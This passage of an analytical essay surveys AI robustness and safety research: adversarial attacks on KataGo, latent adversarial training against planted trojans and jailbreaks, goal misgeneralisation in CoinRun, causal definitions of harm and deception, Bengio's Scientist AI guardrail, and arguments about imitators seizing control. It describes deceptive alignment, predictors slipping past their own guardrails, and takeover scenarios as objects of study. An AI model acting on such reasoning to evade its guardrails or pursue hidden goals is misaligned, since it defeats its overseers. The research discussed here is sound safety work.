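KataGo's results show a weakness in this definition. At 4,096 visits, newly trained adversaries won 97% of games against the 2022 version, 47% against the May 2023 version and 65% against the December 2023 version. The best possible player would presumably win every game against these adversaries, so the percentages can serve as the regret. The running average falls from 97% to 72% and then to about 70%, so KataGo counts as antifragile even though its regret rose between the last two versions. A developer would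 need to track the latest regret and the resources each attack requires, as well as the average.

Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable. They cite a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, there are false beliefs under which the policy that looks best is disastrous. This shows that such beliefs are possible, but not that every system will have them. The paper contains no experiments, and Jin and Lee acknowledge that how to design antifragile methods is still an open problem. They add that theory rules out any guarantee that regret will vanish when an opponent or the environment can change unpredictably, so they aim only to reduce it.

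Jin and Lee criticise developers who only patch each failure after it appears. Tseng and colleagues went further, using nine rounds of attack and retraining to search for new failures before any outside opponent found them. KataGo gained from these attacks, beating all the earlier adversaries, but it remained vulnerable to the next one. Jin and Lee could fairly reply that nine rounds is a short trial.

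### Training against failures nobody has listed

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need for a list of attacks. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, such as the pixels of an image, to make the model fail. The latent version changes the model's internal signals instead. If f is the first part of a network and g is the rest, the two methods solve

ordinary: minimise Σ max over δ of loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)

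latent: minimise Σ max over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where x is an input, y is the correct answer, and δ is a change of limited size. In KataGo, for example, the method might disturb whatever signals represent a group's safety, without anyone having to find a board position that misleads the network. Tseng and colleagues suggest it as a way to speed up the search for attacks, but they did not test it.

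In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on images and text. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output, then trained the models further on clean data without showing them the triggers. They also tested the image classifier on 18 kinds of attack kept out of training.

In image classification, the latent method gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack. It improved a combined measure 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks, so learning from one kind of failure can make another kind worse.

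The advantage was much smaller elsewhere, at 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image and about 1% for a classifier of violent text. With the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, the latent method removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the trojans. Casper and colleagues also found the latent method harder to configure, because the results depend on which layer it disturbs.

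They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) later compared defences and found that latent adversarial training reduced the average success rate of three known attack methods on four open models from 65.1% to 21.7%, although another defence did slightly better. These results show that a model can become more robust to failures it did not see in training. But the attack methods already existed when the researchers trained the models. A test like the one KataGo failed would give an attacker time to develop a new method against the finished model.

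### Failures met and failures invented

Adversarial training improves a program's average performance against the attacks its developers have found. An opponent who can practise against the finished program will use the most effective attack it can find, including attacks the developers missed. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, the known attack won 0% of games, but new ones won 65% and 91%. Good average performance offers little protection because the opponent chooses the distribution shift, as in the worst-case argument for causal predictors.

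The distinction matters less when there is no opponent. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that KataGo can misjudge them and still beat almost everyone. A robot that drops cups can improve by practising on the drops that happen most often, because no opponent is searching for its weaknesses. Penalising a language model's wrong answers works the same way, but only for mistakes it makes while someone is checking.

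When a system faces an opponent, a more useful measure is how much computation a successful attack needs. The defences in Go helped somewhat by that measure. The separate adversary trained against the nine-round defence stopped improving after about 1,400 days of computation on a single graphics processor, and it could still hardly win at 4,096 visits. But another adversary succeeded at much higher visits, so the computation used for one attack can be a poor guide to the minimum needed.

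A developer can also make it harder for attackers to practise by limiting access to the system or updating it while they are still learning to beat it. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that change in response to an attack. Secrecy alone is weaker protection, because an attacker can practise on a similar system. Tencent never released the code for its Go program FineArt, but people beat it with the strategy that the adversary had discovered by playing KataGo.

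## Whether causal understanding makes a system safer or only more capable

KataGo misjudged groups while still playing to win. A system can also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, and causal understanding does not protect against that. Richens and Everitt's theorems imply that a robust agent could use its causal model to pursue any goal over the same variables. If the goal is bad, a better causal model helps the agent pursue it in more situations.

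### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

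The reward was correctly given only for getting the coin. But in every training level, running to the right earned as much as looking for the coin, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. The coin's position misled the agent much as the brake light misled the cloned driver, but the agent still ran and jumped as well as ever, whereas the driver could no longer brake at the right moment. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that ignored the screen and kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%.

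Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for. One part of its network estimated future reward, and another chose actions. The reward estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But the part that chose actions had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there.

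Breaking the correlation by placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels corrected much of this, and agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training on coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Mazes needed more variety, as an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

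Training for average reward can still miss rare exceptions. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its worst expected regret instead. Ignoring the coin causes a large regret in the exceptional level, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep returning to it. The paper proves that an agent close to the best average reward can still have the wrong goal, but one close to the minimax regret cannot. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the minimax-regret policy. They also need a level generator that can produce the exceptions.

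### Will developers fix it anyway?

Some people regard causal confusion as mainly a capability problem. They argue that a confused system performs badly, so developers will fix the confusion as they build better systems, and that a superintelligent system would hardly be confused at all. The 2022 scaling argument largely accepts the point about superintelligence, but it asks whether prediction training could produce such a system, and it notes that models can be confused to different degrees. It also predicts trouble with human concepts, which would matter more for alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) than for competence. And a model that is confused about something connected to its goal might competently pursue the wrong thing.

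CoinRun supports this last point. An agent could predict perfectly how coins, walls and enemies behave and still run past the coin, because training never made the coin its goal. Greater skill would only make it reach the wall more reliably. Developers have good reason to fix failures that customers notice, but this agent scores perfectly until conditions change. Langosco and colleagues think such failures may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

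Further training may not remove a wrong goal either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Most agents went through two stages of training, usually with a different target in each. The researchers then had every agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs, some with shapes and colours that no agent had seen. The choices were consistent enough that, for about 90% of held-out pairs, the researchers could predict which object an agent would choose more often by giving each object a single score.

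After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first target, even ones the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and valued the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training, and developers often rely on the later stages to shape a model's values.

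It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will adopt. Brown and Young's agents mostly relied on shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent that had learned to find a yellow line relied more on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Defining harm, intent and deception

Causal models may also help people to define precisely what a system should avoid. In 2022, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed a definition of harm that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing:

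harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))],

where U measures how well the person fares and E is the average over what might have happened.

Suppose 40% of patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures half of all patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If neither drug's effect depends on whether a patient would have survived without it, 80% of patients survive with either drug. But the first drug harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it. They make up 12% of all patients (60% of the 20% it kills).

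A causal test for intent checks whether an agent would act differently if its action no longer led to the outcome. Moving the coin was a simple test of this kind. The agent still ran right when running right no longer led to the coin, so reaching the coin was not its aim. Under this definition of intent, deception means causing a false belief on purpose, which distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake.

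Such definitions are hard to check because harm in this sense is a counterfactual, at the top of Pearl's hierarchy. A trial of the second drug would show that 80% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones survive, but these figures are consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether an AI considers its decisions harmful. Examiners would need access to the system's internal workings or a reliable causal model of their own. A system that can calculate harm precisely could also use the result to cause harm.

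### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is to build a causal model without goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The proposal is motivated by the concern that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work.

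The design deals with imitation by rewriting the training text. A claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the society's claim is true, to help explain why people say what they say. It can therefore learn that people lie, scheme and protect themselves without learning to do these things.

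The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given the data and a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on these inputs and not on the effects those answers would have. Training therefore uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Developers also must not choose between versions of the predictor based on how well they performed after release. Observations made after release can be added to the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary records.

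A separate program, the guardrail, then decides whether to release each prediction q. People choose an event H that counts as harm, and the predictor Q estimates how much releasing q would raise its log-odds in context c:

Δ = logit Q(H|c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H|c, do(withhold q)),

where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the probability of harm is 1% without the prediction and 2% with it, Δ is about 0.70. The guardrail withholds the prediction if Δ reaches a set threshold.

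That leaves the possibility that training accidentally produces a predictor that underestimates harm and so gets past its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, in three steps:

1. Serious harms, such as an escape from human control, require many wrong safety judgements that fit together, or very large errors.
2. Among randomly initialised predictors with about the same training error, very few make such a coordinated set of mistakes.
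3. Training does not seek out those few, because it never rewards consequences.

Their theorem combines the last two steps. At any point in training,

P(predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C limits how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand.

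The proof takes only a few lines, so its result depends almost entirely on R and C, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice. Tests could show that R is large but could not prove that it is small. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if its guardrail made 10,000 separate mistakes. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

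The tiny figure assumes that the mistakes are independent, which the theorem does not require. If all 10,000 mistakes came from one misconception that 1% of predictors shared, the figure would be 1%. KataGo's trouble with rings looks like a single misconception, with no hidden goal behind it. Causal confusion about the signs of danger could cause a guardrail to fail in the same way.

The paper sets out other limits. The program that rewrites the data has not been built, and the paper only lists what it must do. The accuracy argument assumes ever more data and computation. The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or dangers that the data are insufficient to reveal. It also assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk low if the predictor were perfect, although small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 releases added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, the probability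 of disaster could rise from one in a million to about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections. One is that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose that a bank run has a 5% chance if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if it is higher. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both prove accurate. A predictor that training rewarded for accuracy after release might learn to bring about whichever outcome was easier to predict. Scientist AI instead treats publication as an intervention and looks for forecasts that satisfy

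q = Q(run|do(publish q)).

If several forecasts qualify, code outside the predictor, which people can inspect, chooses among them and can pick the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none qualify, the code can pick the forecast that comes closest.

Another objection is that a predictor might contain knowledge that its answers do not reflect. The proposed remedy is to make it explain its estimates through statements in ordinary language. It must also estimate the probability of each statement, and the statements must be consistent with one another. This makes a false explanation harder to sustain, but Bengio and colleagues accept that knowledge the system cannot put into words could stay hidden.

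*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that no system can work out the right causal model without acting or making causal assumptions, so Scientist AI will fall behind systems that explore. This is too strong, because fixed data can include other people's experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues showed. Where the data fit several causal models, an honest predictor should spread its probability over them. It would then be uncertain about the effects of many new actions, and a cautious guardrail would often withhold its answers, which would reduce the system's usefulness more than its safety.

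The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, also reports the practical criticisms that the design may work less well in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio told him that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. An accurate predictor would still be a causal model that anyone could use for their own purposes.

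### Copying people

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had that control. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and Cohen and Hutter expect advanced imitators to be accurate.

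They answer six arguments to the contrary, two by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the others by Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Most of these describe how some part of the imitator could take over its behaviour:

| Argument | What would go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that directs the system's attention seizes resources to improve its predictions | Its actions have only ever affected the computation, so it has no reason to model their effects on the world |
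| Cartesian demon | The imitator concludes that alien beings are producing its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they insert | The same data have a simpler explanation without the beings |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Do this optimally" is simpler than "do this as a human would", so the imitator learns the former | Human behaviour is easy to tell from optimal behaviour |
| Character destiny | The imitator continues a story in which an AI destroys humanity | The human author it imitates does not know how to take over the real world |
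| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planners requires a planner, which plans to take control | A simulated plan helps to make a prediction, but nothing carries it out |
| Deceptive alignment | A part with its own goal imitates well in training and acts on the goal later | Training would wear away a part that only ever approves the imitation |

Cohen and Hutter admit that the last reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. Their conclusion also covers only the risk of human extinction. Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, warn that imitation may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and a system with such drives could do great damage without causing extinction.

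The argument's main premise is good imitation, but it leaves out distribution shift. Training makes an imitator hard to tell from a person only in the kinds of situations the data cover. Critics point out that there are no data on what people would do with total control over humanity, and that some might well choose to rule over everyone else.

Brittleness weakens the argument but probably doesn't defeat it. The cloned cars and robot arms described earlier mostly failed by staying still or repeating familiar movements. Taking control of the world would require a long series of successful actions in situations unlike the training data, where a clone's errors compound. A brittle imitator is therefore more likely to cause accidents than to take over. An accident could still be catastrophic if the imitator controlled a system in which a single mistake can't be undone.

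The danger would be greater if an imitator's skills carried over to new situations but its goals did not, as in CoinRun. A system trained to imitate players who always found the coin on the right might also learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. How much damage this could do depends partly on whether imitators can become more capable than people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect this from pure imitation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, disagrees, arguing that a system trained on almost everyone's writing could combine their abilities, use fast search tools and run as millions of copies that communicate with each other.

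Current language models start as imitators and are then trained by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the imitator's behaviour. For an action that the agent always takes and the imitator would take with probability p, the standard penalty is ln(1/p). If the imitator gives a harmful action a probability of one in a billion in a familiar situation, the penalty is 20.7. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot be as sure what a person would do. If it gives the action a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty falls to 4.6, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person's behaviour.

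### Asking before acting

A third approach is to make systems recognise situations their training did not cover and act cautiously in them. A research agenda on generalisation gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a clear worktop. If it later finds a vase there, its training data do not show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalises the point with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, every example of safe behaviour is also an example of saferous behaviour. The agenda therefore proposes that an agent in doubt should do nothing, switch to a safe fallback, or ask for help.

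*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability that a person would take each action, and asks the person what to do with whatever probability is left over. Suppose one plausible model of a driver gives a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of driving on, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the lower figure for each action, so it brakes 60% of the time, drives on 10% and asks 30%. As it learns, the plausible models come to agree and it asks less often.

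An imitator of this kind can be no better than the person it copies. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a cautious agent that pursues a reward but should still mostly act as its mentor would, and argues informally that such an agent would outperform some mentors. But these methods are hard to put into practice. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, nobody yet knows how to approximate cautious Bayesian imitation tractably.

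Simpler forms of caution have had mixed results. Researchers working on the agenda tested ways for agents in CoinRun and a maze to notice that the goal had moved and ask for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without solving it. This is probably because a level with a moved coin contains only familiar objects in a different arrangement. The simple rule works in a game, where wasted time does no harm, but it would not help the coffee robot, which might break the vase in its first few seconds.

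Causal knowledge could help an agent decide which changes to ask about. In a game that rewards reaching a coin, for example, moving the coin matters but changing the background colour does not. The agent can tell these changes apart only if it knows what the reward depends on. Otherwise, it would have to ask about every change or risk missing the important one.

The agenda's researchers also proved that an agent can avoid catastrophe in an unfamiliar environment by asking a mentor for help. In their proof, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. They also tested telling language-model agents to quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Average safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

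One objection is that an agent with a bad goal would avoid asking. The agenda's answer is to train the agent to be cautious by keeping it uncertain about its objective, so that it can gain from asking. This would not help an agent that is confidently wrong, as KataGo was about its rings of stones. A rule to ask when in doubt would have taken effect too late to help KataGo.
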